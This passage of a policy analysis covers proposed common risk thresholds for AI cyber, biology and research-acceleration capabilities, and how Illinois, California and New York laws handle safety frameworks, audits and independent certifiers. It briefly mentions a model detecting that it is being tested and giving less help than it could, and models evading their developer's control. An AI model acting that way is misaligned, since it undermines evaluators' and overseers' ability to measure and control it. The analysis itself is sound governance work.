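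OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Mythos Preview both reached the common cyber threshold in April 2026. OpenAI classed GPT-5.5 as High under its own framework and added safeguards. Mythos Preview did better than GPT-5.5 on the test, but its result triggered nothing under Anthropic's framework, which had no cyber threshold. The common floor would have required stronger safeguards for both models.

Such a floor is common only if evaluators run and score the test the same way. Models do up to 59% better with a budget of 100 million tokens than with 10 million, and researchers found no point at which the gains stopped. Scoring also varies. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) uses the same simulated attack but counts progress through nine milestones over five runs. Even counts of full successes can differ: for GPT-5.5, Anterola and colleagues give 2 out of 10, taken from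 OpenAI's own report, while AISI gives 3.

The proposed rule also has a statistical weakness. It requires the lower end of a confidence interval to lie above zero so that one lucky run can't decide the result, but with the type of interval chosen, a single success always meets that condition. The number of attempts therefore becomes part of the threshold. A model that succeeds one time in ten has a 35% chance of getting through ten attempts without triggering the floor, but only a 4% chance of getting through thirty. Developers must fix the number in advance, but the proposal doesn't specify what it should be.

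The floor will also need replacing, because a test can't distinguish between leading models once they all pass it. Mythos Preview has already completed AISI's second simulated attack, the first model to do so. Anterola and colleagues outline higher levels for finding software flaws unaided and for breaking into well-defended systems, but they give an exact trigger only for the lowest level.

### Why biology yielded no number

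The formula for biological weapons is the same, with deaths in place of dollars, but it has no values filled in. Cybercrime happens constantly, so researchers can correct a bad estimate against the record. Sophisticated biological attacks almost never happen, so the number of attempts is close to zero, nobody has observed the success rate, and any death toll is hypothetical. Experts can estimate all three, but there is no record to check their estimates against. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports similar concerns among experts, who pointed to uncertain biological data and the role of hands-on skill, which is hard to measure.

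Anterola and colleagues also looked for a biological equivalent of The Last Ones. It had to be hard enough that models could still improve on it, trusted by other researchers, and broad enough to cover the whole path from plan to attack. They found nothing that met all three conditions. Tests of knowledge cover the early stages, and models already score near the maximum on some of these tests.

Anthropic's trials with human participants come closest to covering the whole path, but outsiders cannot repeat them. Participants' protocols scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 as without it. With Opus 4.5 the figure was 1.97, just short of the warning level of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Anthropic then judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The samples were small and Anthropic gave no confidence intervals, so both the rise and the fall may be due to chance.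 A model may also detect that it is being tested and give less help than it could.

The most important missing evidence is on how much AI helps at the hardest stages, which depend on materials and practical skill. If AI advice raises the chance of success in planning from 50% to 100%, but the chance of getting through all the later stages stays at 1 in 1,000, the overall chance rises from 1 in 2,000 to 1 in 1,000. Better planning cannot raise it further. Laboratory automation and biological design tools may be making the later stages easier, but nobody has published stage-by-stage expert estimates of how much.

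*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) nevertheless estimates the harm from epidemics started by individuals or very small groups. In its scenario, AI enables a further 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning the attack. Expected deaths would then rise from 2,000 to 14,000 a year, an increase Righetti values at about $100 billion. The 90% interval for the 14,000 estimate is 1,200 to 305,000.

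Six subject experts and five highly rated forecasters reviewed the model. Their median estimates put the rise at 2,000 to 8,000 deaths, which at the same value per death comes to about $50 billion. If a regulator had set a limit of $75 billion, the AI model would fail on Righetti's estimate and pass on the reviewers', though both lie well within each other's range of uncertainty. Righetti offers the calculation as a way to inform decisions and locate disagreements, and it does that well, but using it as a pass mark for a certificate would imply more precision than the estimates have.

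### Measuring acceleration in AI research

Automated AI research could cause harm in too many ways to model, so Anterola and colleagues measure the speed of progress instead. They looked for the least demanding threshold that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had already accepted. OpenAI's threshold is progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months. Anthropic's threshold, which it has since revised, was double the earlier rate, measured over a year, and Google's did not include a number.

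If "several months" means three, the first two thresholds allow the same amount of extra progress. At five times the normal rate for a quarter of a year, a company gains (5 − 1) × ¼, or one additional year of normal progress. At double the rate for a year, it gains (2 − 1) × 1, which is the same. The authors therefore propose a common threshold of five times the normal rate for at least three months. Their test has three steps:

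1. Measure the abilities of successive models on one index. They suggest the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks.
2. Calculate the normal rate of progress from a fixed past period.
3. Compare a company's latest leading model with its leading model from at least three months earlier, and divide that rate of progress by the normal one.

Mythos Preview scored 161, up 16 points from the 145 that Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 134 days earlier. This is a rate of 43.6 points a year, compared with a normal rate of 16.4, based on two Claude models released about a year apart. Progress had therefore sped up by a factor of 2.66, well below the threshold of 5. Mythos Preview would have had to gain 30 points to cross it.

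This is the clearest of the three tests, but the scores came from Anthropic. Anthropic uses a different selection of benchmarks from Epoch's and warns that the two versions are not directly comparable. The test also relies on release dates, so a company could stay under the limit by delaying a release. It cannot show whether AI or more computing power caused the acceleration, though the authors reply that faster progress may justify more safeguards whatever its cause.

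The larger problem is that the floor ignores any speed-up below a factor of five, however long it lasts. A company that progressed at four times the normal rate for a year would gain three extra years of progress, three times the minimum gain that triggers the floor, without crossing it. It would cross Anthropic's threshold if AI caused the speed-up. A limit on accumulated extra progress would avoid this problem. The calculation shows only that a factor of five is compatible with what the companies had already promised, not that it is safe.

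### A common number or a common procedure

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that numerical risk scores can hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision, especially when used to compare different kinds of risk. It also suggests that consistent thresholds, as in aviation, could help outsiders understand the risks and the companies' choices.

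AI regulators have no obvious figure to copy for an acceptable level of risk, because agreement on one is rare even in older industries. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the accepted yearly chance of an accident killing 1,000 people ranged from one in a million to one in 100 billion, depending on the industry and country.

Regulators can standardise a good deal without a common risk threshold, starting with the baseline against which risk is measured. Ziosi and colleagues report that developers compare a new model's risk with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Suppose a developer releases five models, each adding $0.9 billion a year in expected harm compared with the one before. Measured against the previous model, every release stays under a $1 billion limit, though the total rises by $4.5 billion a year. Requiring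 all developers to measure from the same fixed date would reveal the cumulative increase, whatever limit the regulator later chose.

A common floor looks feasible now for cyberattacks, where outsiders can watch a model complete a defined task, and for the speed of AI progress once everyone uses the same index. In biology, a regulator could require every developer to run the same trial, with enough participants to give meaningful results, and to publish the uncertainty along with the score. Buyers and regulators could then compare developers, which they cannot do today, but they still would not know at what score a model becomes too dangerous to release. If each developer sets that score itself, certification will still be based on developer-defined standards, although outsiders will at least be able to see whose standard is stricter.

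## Illinois, California and New York: auditing developers against their own frameworks

Three US states have written developer-defined standards into law. California's SB 53 (enacted in September 2025), New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315 all require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. None of the laws specifies how strict the framework must be. From 2028, Illinois will also require every large developer to hire an outside auditor each year, which no US law had done before.

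California adopted SB 53 after its governor vetoed SB 1047, a tougher bill that included mandatory audits. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) concludes that SB 53 "merely provides disclosure of intentions". This slightly understates the law, because a California Legislature bill analysis lists a developer's failure to comply with its own framework among the violations that carry a fine. The state will have difficulty finding out about breaches, however. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) predicts that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions.

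Illinois legislators added the audit to close this gap. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records votes of 52–5 in the Senate and 110–0 in the House. Anthropic and OpenAI both supported the bill.

### Topics without levels

The three laws apply in full to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, with their affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue the year before. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, such a company must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework that describes how it approaches ten topics:

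- incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices
- "defining and assessing thresholds" for dangerous capabilities
- applying mitigations when assessments call for them
- reviewing assessments and mitigations before deploying a model or using it extensively in-house
- using third parties to assess risks and mitigations
- updating the framework
- securing unreleased model weights
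- responding to critical safety incidents
- internal governance
- managing risks from the company's own use of its models

The Act sets no minimum level for any of these. One company could promise to protect its weights against foreign intelligence services and another only against ordinary criminals, and both would have covered the topic.

The closest thing to a common number is the definition of catastrophic risk, which is virtually identical in the three states according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on or use of a frontier model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which a model does one of three things:

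- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with no meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes harm from information already public in similar form, harm from lawful federal government activity, and harm to which the model did not materially contribute.

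These figures set a minimum severity for an incident, but the laws don't limit how likely one may be. One company could accept a 1-in-100 yearly chance of such an incident and another only 1 in 100,000, and both could publish frameworks that cover all ten topics.

The Act's definition of catastrophic risk is also narrower than some developers' frameworks. It seems to exclude an attack on a company in which a criminal gang directs a model through each step, because humans are supervising the model. OpenAI's and Google's cyber thresholds cover a model's help with such an attack. Since the Act defines a framework as a set of protocols for managing catastrophic risks, developers could dispute whether the state can hold them to commitments about other risks.

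### The Illinois audit

The auditor conducts an "independent audit of compliance with the requirements of this Section". That section requires a large developer to have and follow a framework, publish a report with each new model, send the state regular summaries of risks from internal use, and not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so on a plain reading the audit does not cover it. Lawyers disagree about the audit's scope. Wilson Sonsini describes an audit of the framework requirements, whereas Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes an audit of the whole Act.

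An auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier safety, and must follow generally accepted auditing standards. The Act creates no licence, register or disciplinary board for auditors. In an opinion piece in The Korea Times, James and Chase Malackowski write that it describes "a profession that does not exist". They co-founded an AI assurance company and would gain from such a profession, but Homewood and colleagues see the same shortage. Homewood's team rated six types of firm that could do this work and found none strong in both frontier AI and compliance reviews. The big accounting firms know how to run a review but have little AI expertise, while evaluation firms such as METR have the AI expertise but little experience with compliance reviews. The Act's wording would allow an accounting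 firm to hire the evaluators as subcontractors.

The rules on auditor independence are limited. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not tie the auditor's fee to the findings. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, and may keep the same one indefinitely. Brundage and colleagues would add cooling-off periods for staff who move between developers and auditors, limits on how much an auditor can depend on one client, and a body that can inspect auditors and revoke their credentials.

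Developers must give the auditor access to all materials "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what they publish. They may restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read everything on their premises. The Illinois Act doesn't expressly entitle the auditor to test models or interview staff, so an auditor who wants to do either may have to show that it is necessary or negotiate for it.

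The auditor's signed report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe and explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. Another clause exempts unredacted reports held by either office from public records requests, so the drafters evidently expected officials to obtain some.

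The audit produces no certificate, and a bad report doesn't stop a developer from releasing models. Only the attorney general can act on it, by suing for a civil penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. These limits are the same whether a developer skips the audit or violates its own framework. New York set the same limits when it amended its law, down from $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The smallest company these laws fully cover takes in about $1.4 million a day, more than the maximum fine for a first violation.

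### Whether the auditor may judge adequacy

The Illinois text does not task the auditor with deciding whether a framework would keep risk acceptably low. The audit section uses the word "adequacy" only once, in the list of topics, which requires the developer to describe how it reviews the adequacy of its own mitigations. An auditor can report that a framework omits this topic, or that the developer skipped a review it had promised. A developer that holds the review but wrongly concludes that weak safeguards are enough has still complied.

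Two provisions come closer to an adequacy assessment. One is the detailed assessment of internal controls, which calls for the auditor's own judgement. But the Act ties it to implementation, such as whether the company has appointed senior people to carry out its duties and given them enough power. The other is the ban on misleading statements, which applies only to claims the developer makes. If a developer claims that its safeguards prevent weapons misuse and they plainly do not, the auditor could report a breach, unless the developer made the claim in good faith and had reasonable grounds for it.

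The Act does not forbid an auditor from adding an opinion on adequacy, because its list of required report contents is not exhaustive. But such an opinion would have no legal effect, and a developer expecting criticism could leave it out of the audit contract. The auditor's recommendations are also meant to address how the developer can better ensure compliance, rather than how it can make its models safer.

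Brundage and colleagues propose a broader audit that would measure a company against applicable regulations and industry best practices as well as its own policies. Auditors would define their own tests and criteria for success instead of validating the ones the company chose. Illinois gives outside standards a limited role by requiring frameworks to describe how the company incorporates them. If a respected standard for biological safeguards appeared, a developer would have to explain its approach to that standard, but could say it had decided not to follow it.

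### Developers A and B in Illinois

Under the Illinois law, developer A's auditor would find that A released a model with 3 failures per 1,000 attempts after promising no more than 1. The auditor would have to decide whether one breach in five releases is a material deviation, and whether A has "substantially complied" despite it. If the breach is material, the report has to explain why it happened, which a pass or fail result would not show. A could also face a fine.

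Developer B's worst model fails 40 times in 1,000, which is within B's limit of 50, so B would get a clean report. The auditor could object only if B had described its safeguards misleadingly, and honestly publishing a lax limit is not misleading.

A's easiest remedy is still to raise its limit from 1 to 5, but it would now have to disclose the change. Illinois requires a developer that materially changes its framework to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The deadline runs from the change, so A could apparently raise its limit on the day it releases a model and publish its justification four weeks later. Unless A's own framework required more notice, its auditor would have no breach to report.

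### How much an audit can establish

Homewood and colleagues set out three levels of ambition for compliance reviews. They meant the scheme for voluntary reviews, but it also shows which choices Illinois made and which it left open.

| | Minimalist | More ambitious | Comprehensive | Illinois audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer | Big accounting firm | Accounting firm and AI evaluation firm | Accounting firm and experts in several fields | Any competent party with no financial interest |
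| Evidence | Organisation charts, board minutes, public documents | Also internal procedures and staff interviews | Also daily operations and technical systems | Materials "reasonably necessary" |
| Yardstick | The framework as written | A short list of specific controls | A detailed list of controls | Left open |
| Public disclosure | That a review took place | The overall result | A summary report | A summary and a redacted report |
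| Effect of a breach | No delay | Some actions wait until a few key areas comply | Some actions wait until a wider set of key areas complies | No automatic delay, possible fine |
| Timing | No fixed schedule | Yearly | Yearly | Yearly |

Illinois has strict rules on disclosure and timing but prescribes few consequences. It also leaves open what evidence auditors use and what standard they apply, the choices that most affect the value of their findings. An auditor who reads only board minutes and public documents would learn A's limit but might never see the test result that broke it. Another auditor might rerun the test. Both could report that their client had substantially complied, and a buyer who saw only those conclusions would not know how differently the two had reached them. The full reports, however, must describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed.

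Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which would make such differences explicit. Each level represents a degree of confidence in an audit's conclusions, whatever standard the auditor applies. The costs are rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Typical length | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor can miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps between policies and documents | Gaps between documents and actual practice; any concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
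| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Negligence; cherry-picked results; gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems in areas not sampled; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion among several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Deliberate deception, including small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

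Illinois does not specify a level. An AAL-1 audit can't properly establish whether a company followed its own framework, because it relies largely on the company's account of its conduct. AAL-2 is the first level at which an auditor checks that account, by reproducing some of the company's tests, reading its decision records and interviewing staff from several departments. Brundage and colleagues thought AAL-2 would become feasible by mid-2026 if developers and auditors invested in it, and AAL-3 possibly by early 2027. When they wrote, they considered AAL-3 very difficult and AAL-4 infeasible. The maximum first fine for having no audit is about the price of an AAL-2 audit, so a developer that wants to save money may have little financial reason to buy one.

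Checking A's precise promise would be expensive even for a willing auditor. A's offending model has a true failure rate of 3 in 1,000. If the auditor repeats the test with 1,000 new attempts, there is a 20% chance that the model will fail at most once and appear to meet the limit. With 5,000 attempts, the chance of appearing to comply falls below 1%, but the larger test may cost five times as much if skilled people have to make the attempts by hand.

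An audit may improve behaviour even when it misses breaches. Homewood and colleagues cite research in which employees performed better when they expected an audit, although that research comes from other fields. They also list reasons to distrust clean reports: auditors want to keep large clients, employees may hold back damaging information for fear of retaliation, and staff may follow the rules more carefully around a scheduled yearly review than during the rest of the year.

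### Do the laws reward vague promises?

The main objection to these laws is that a precise promise becomes a liability. The attorney general can enforce a limit of 1 failure in 1,000 much more easily than a promise of "appropriate safeguards". The fines are small, but a published report of a deviation could embarrass a company. Homewood and colleagues also warn that a review showing that a company knew of a danger and did not respond could help establish negligence in a later lawsuit. A cautious lawyer would advise A to delete its number. If enough developers took that advice, the audits would become a formality.

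There is little direct evidence that this has happened. Vague wording, such as OpenAI's "speculative" thresholds of 2023, was common before any of the laws took effect, so liability cannot have caused all of it. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher says developers weaken their promises because of competition.

Anthropic's conduct fits the objection best. When SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the company wrote a separate compliance framework to meet the law and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, which may go further than the law requires. A developer that does this can word its legally required framework cautiously and keep its ambitious promises in a document the state may not be able to enforce. The split also has innocent reasons, since the laws require topics that the voluntary policy was not written to cover. An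 attorney general might still argue that the voluntary policy meets the statutory definition of a framework, a question no court has yet had to decide. The ban on misleading statements also applies to claims about managing catastrophic risk wherever a developer makes them.

Defenders of the laws can reply that before 2026 a company could break a precise promise without legal penalty. Anthropic, which endorsed SB 53, pointed out that the law makes developers publicly accountable for their commitments and formalises what leading companies already did. A company also can't omit a required topic, and it has to publicly justify any material weakening of its framework. The laws therefore constrain developers that have already made strong promises. They constrain a newcomer like B much less, because its first framework can be lax from the start, leaving no weakening to justify.

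Homewood and colleagues suggest two remedies that need no common criteria. Developers could replace optional clauses, such as Anthropic's on consulting outside experts, with a list of the circumstances in which they will act. Reviewers could name every commitment that was too unclear to check. An Illinois auditor could name these commitments, and if the list were published, developers would benefit somewhat less from vague wording. This would not affect B's limit of 50, because that limit is already clear.

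### A national standard or a patchwork

Lawyers who have compared the three laws disagree on whether they form a single standard. Davis Wright Tremaine considers them a de facto national compliance standard, because developers of the most advanced models operate in all three states and nationwide. CNHI's *Illinois bill regulating powerful AI models advances* reports that Illinois lawmakers sought such a standard at the urging of industry lobbyists. OpenAI has endorsed the approach as "reverse federalism", according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* (2026).

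Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see an "emerging patchwork" instead. Some of the differences they list are out of date. For example, they say New York has an extra test based on $100 million in computing costs, but the final RAISE Act adopted California's definition of a covered model, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains. Latham & Watkins' comparison shows the remaining differences.

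| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Yearly |
| Registration with the state | No | Every two years | Every year |
| Maximum fine | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

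The text of the laws better supports the case for a national standard. A developer can meet the strictest version of each rule in the table by writing one framework for all three states, reporting every incident within 72 hours and commissioning one yearly audit. The rules could still diverge. Each state's attorney general will decide separately which breaches to pursue, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains a section on rulemaking authority, which could lead to requirements that the other states lack. The federal government may also intervene, since a presidential order directs agencies to challenge state AI laws.

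The states' requirements therefore differ little from one another, because the states left the hardest choices to developers. Legislators could agree on a list of topics without first agreeing on how often a safeguard may fail. Standards still differ between developers, and California's SB 813 would move the choice of criteria from developers to certifiers.

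## California's SB 813: certifiers propose the criteria

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 813 on 9 September 2026. A state agency will designate private assessors as independent verification organisations (IVOs), and each applicant must tell the agency which benchmarks and methods it proposes to use. Developers do not have to hire an IVO. The bill took about eighteen months to reach this form. Its drafters gave the job of writing the standard first to private certifiers, then to a state commission, and finally back to the certifiers.

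### Who wrote the standard in each draft

The March 2025 text created "multistakeholder regulatory organizations", private bodies that would certify AI models and applications. Each applicant would send the attorney general a plan covering its audits, measurable standards, how long its certificates would last, and its approach to risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The attorney general could accept or reject the plan but not modify it.

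A certificate would have given companies a defence against claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a company that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software but puts the cars on the road anyway, and one kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could recover nothing from the company or the developer.

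Fathom, an AI policy group that hoped to become a certifier, sponsored the bill. It told the committee that it was one of only a handful of bodies with the necessary expertise. Trial lawyers and consumer groups opposed the legal shield. The California Chamber of Commerce objected that terms like "heightened care" were too vague, and TechNet, a technology trade group, preferred established bodies such as ISO. In response, the bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, agreed to replace the shield with a presumption that a certified developer had taken due care, which a plaintiff could overcome with evidence. He also agreed to have the attorney general set baseline requirements for certifiers' plans. The bill still stalled in May 2025.

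The bill returned in January 2026 with a state commission replacing the attorney general. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026), the certifiers, now called IVOs, would still apply their own requirements, while the commission would compare their standards and publish its findings. The analysis's summary of the bill no longer included any legal protection for developers.

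The June 2026 text moved the writing of standards to the commission. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), the commission would publish a "minimum compliance standard" for judging whether a system met California law and an "advanced safety standard" for judging whether it went substantially further. The advanced criteria included whether a developer's safeguards were adequate and whether the remaining risk was appropriate, given the likelihood and potential severity of harm. Outside experts could propose advanced standards, but the commission would evaluate them. This draft would have given California a common adequacy assessment, which the Illinois audit lacks, but developers could have declined it.

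The Chamber of Commerce replied that no seven commissioners could know enough to set standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other field that uses AI. It also asked whether the standards would be advice or binding rules. TechNet argued that a California definition of what exceeds the minimum would add to a patchwork of state requirements. Supporters, including the Alliance for Secure AI, wanted a standing commission because it could update technical requirements faster than the legislature.

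Legislators then deleted the commission and both standards from the bill. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's *Suspense File Hearing, August 13, 2026* (2026) lists only one change, the removal of some contingency language. LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026) records further amendments on 24 and 26 August, so the deletions were probably made then, days before the final votes. Deleting the commission and standards met the Chamber's main objection, but the committee documents don't record who asked for it.

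| Version | Author of the criteria | Authority that designates certifiers | What an assessed developer gains in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Each certifier | Attorney general | A defence against most injury and damage claims |
| May 2025 | Each certifier, above baseline rules for its plan | Attorney general | A presumption of due care |
| January 2026 | Each IVO | State commission | Nothing listed |
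| June 2026 | State commission | State agency, using the commission's criteria | Nothing at first; a July amendment made audits relevant evidence |
| September 2026 (law) | Each IVO proposes its own | Government Operations Agency | An audit may count as relevant evidence |

### What the signed law leaves to certifiers

The signed text, which GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces, gives the Government Operations Agency until January 2028 to publish its criteria for designating IVOs. The agency must at least consider whether an applicant can assess the risks of an AI system, has enough technical experts, manages its conflicts of interest and is independent of the companies it assesses. Because these factors all concern the quality of the assessor rather than how safe a model has to be, California will accredit IVOs without setting the standard they apply.

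The law requires the agency, "to the extent practicable", to align its procedures and criteria with existing audit standards to promote consistency, comparability and reliability. But this duty covers the agency's rules for IVOs, not the tests that IVOs run. One IVO could measure safeguard failures with a team of expert attackers and another with a public benchmark, and both could meet the designation criteria.

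Each IVO must send the agency and the legislature a yearly summary of its standards and methods, along with any changes to the information in its application. If the summaries are detailed enough, a hospital or regulator could at least tell which IVO is stricter. But IVOs may redact trade secrets and security details, and the statute does not require them to get approval before changing a test. The agency could add that requirement when it writes its rules.

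The signed law also dropped the 2025 provisions on certifying and decertifying models. An IVO could still issue a certificate privately, but the state must publish a statement that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system.

In some audits the developer would still supply the standard. SB 813 defines a covered AI audit as one that assesses the internal controls, processes or systems a company needs to comply with state law. For the largest developers, the relevant law is SB 53, which requires them to follow their own frameworks. An IVO auditing developer B under SB 53 could choose its own test of B's safeguards, but it would compare the result with B's own limit of 50 failures in 1,000. If the IVO also judged whether 50 was too high, it would be applying its own standard. SB 813 allows this, since IVOs can register without conducting audits of legal compliance.

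If someone later sues a company, the fact that it underwent an audit "in accordance with a standard identified under this chapter" is relevant to the case but does not settle it. Because the final amendments removed the state's own standards, it is unclear whether only standards identified by the agency and its working groups qualify, or whether an IVO's own methods do too. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

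### A register of auditors

Newsom signed a companion law, AB 1405, the same day. Starting in January 2029, it requires anyone who offers or conducts a covered AI audit in California to be registered with the Government Operations Agency. IVO status is an optional second tier above registration.

According to Mondaq, an auditor registers by listing its services, its certifications and the laws it audits against. It must also submit a standard operating procedure that refers to standards from organizations such as ISO and NIST, the US standards body. Auditors may not review their own earlier work, or take on an audit if a financial or other interest could impair their objectivity. They also may not assign staff who had material responsibility for the audit's subject at the audited company in the previous twelve months. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules and refer the case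 to the attorney general.

These rules fill some of the gaps in the Illinois law, but they don't make auditors' conclusions comparable, because auditors must report whether each company followed its own safety standards. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told CIO Dive that safety auditing works best against a defined set of expectations. She considered the two laws a small step towards a uniform standard.

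OpenAI's global affairs chief, Lehane, announced the company's support for both bills in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. After the signing, OpenAI said it would prefer mandatory assessments under federal law.

### The theory of regulatory markets

SB 813 resembles a proposal by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, in *Regulatory Markets* (2023). They argue that governments lack the technical knowledge to write good rules for AI, and that self-regulation does not make companies answer to the public. Their alternative has four parts:

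1. The government sets the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate of accidents.
2. It licenses private regulators whose methods can achieve that outcome.
3. Every company must buy the services of a licensed regulator, but can choose which one.
4. The regulators compete to achieve the outcome at lower cost, and the government withdraws the licences of those that fail.

Competition among private regulators is supposed to make the rules adaptable. If models begin to pass a cyber test easily, a regulator can introduce a harder one within weeks, and a regulator that finds a cheaper way to detect the same danger will win clients. Clients cannot avoid the required outcome by switching regulators, because the government has set the same outcome for all of them.

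Fathom describes IVOs in similar terms, as bodies that would adjust their oversight as technology and risks change. But the signed law includes only part of the Hadfield and Clark scheme. It makes hiring an IVO voluntary and sets no outcomes that IVOs must achieve. The June draft was closer to their scheme on outcomes. Omidyar Network, a philanthropic investment group that supported it, described a system in which the state would set goals for safety, privacy, security and accuracy, and independent experts would verify whether AI systems met them. By removing the two standards, legislators also removed the mechanism that would have stopped IVOs from competing on leniency.

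Fathom's own examples of successful private governance suggest that this omission matters. One is the Financial Accounting Standards Board, a private body that writes the accounting rules for US companies. Accounting firms compete for audit clients, but they all audit against the Board's rules. The example shows that one private body can write a good standard, but it isn't evidence that several bodies can write competing ones. Fathom also cites LEED, a rating scheme for green buildings that has several levels of award, all set by one organization.

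Other legislatures are considering similar schemes. TechNet's letter to the Assembly committee cites a pilot programme in Connecticut's SB 5 and an IVO proposal in Ohio's HB 628, and Virginia has opted for a study. Members of Congress have proposed licensing IVOs federally. A pilot or a study commits a state to less than California's law does, and may show whether different assessors reach the same verdict on the same model before anyone has to rely on them. TechNet worries that each state will define best practice differently, so that IVOs would differ between states as well as within them. SB 813 reduces duplication somewhat by letting companies reuse audits from elsewhere that meet California's requirements.

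### Shopping for an easy certifier

The main objection to competing certifiers is that developers will choose the most lenient one. The Senate Judiciary Committee raised this objection in 2025, warning that competition for business would give certifiers an incentive to lower their standards and could create a "race to the bottom".

Developer B could choose an IVO that is likely to pass it. Suppose one IVO allows 10 safeguard failures in 1,000 and another allows 50. B's worst model fails 40 times in 1,000, so B hires the second. If the state imposed a common limit of 10, B could instead hire an IVO with a weaker test. If that IVO's testers found only one failure in five, they would record 8 in 1,000, and B would pass.

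Shopping among certifiers can work even when they are all honest and equally strict. Suppose a model is slightly too dangerous to pass, but testing is imprecise, so each IVO has a 30% chance of passing it by mistake. A developer that approaches three IVOs and publishes only the best result has a 66% chance of getting a pass, if the IVOs' errors are independent. To prevent this, California could require developers to disclose every IVO they engaged, including those they dropped.

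Credit rating agencies are a discouraging precedent. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the banks that packaged mortgages into securities chose and paid the agencies that rated them. The US government formally recognised certain agencies, and financial regulations gave their ratings legal weight. Each agency used its own models, and a bank that disliked one agency's preliminary view could go to another. Congress's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission (2011) reported that Moody's eventually downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

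California's IVOs would share several of these features. The state would recognise them, they would use their own methods, and the companies they assess would pay them. Clients might simply pick the most lenient assessor, or assessors might become more lenient to attract clients. Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013) examined both possibilities in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, a study of collateralised debt obligations, which are securities built from bundles of other debts. Securities with top ratings from both Moody's and Standard & Poor's defaulted more often than those with a top rating from only one of them. If banks had simply picked the more generous agency, the securities with only one top rating should have performed worse. The agencies also raised ratings above what their own models supported when a competitor's assumptions were more lenient.

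This evidence suggests the agencies relaxed their standards to keep up with one another. If IVOs behaved the same way, a hospital could not protect itself by asking suppliers for two certificates. An IVO could also relax its methods gradually while keeping its designation, because the state will not prescribe the tests.

An IVO's approval is worth less to a developer than a top credit rating was to a bank. Many investors needed highly rated securities to satisfy their regulators, but California does not require anyone to obtain an IVO's approval, and courts do not have to defer to it. The 2025 draft was much more like the rating system, because a certificate would have protected a developer from most lawsuits. Removing that protection gave developers less reason to look for a lenient certifier, but also less reason to hire one at all.

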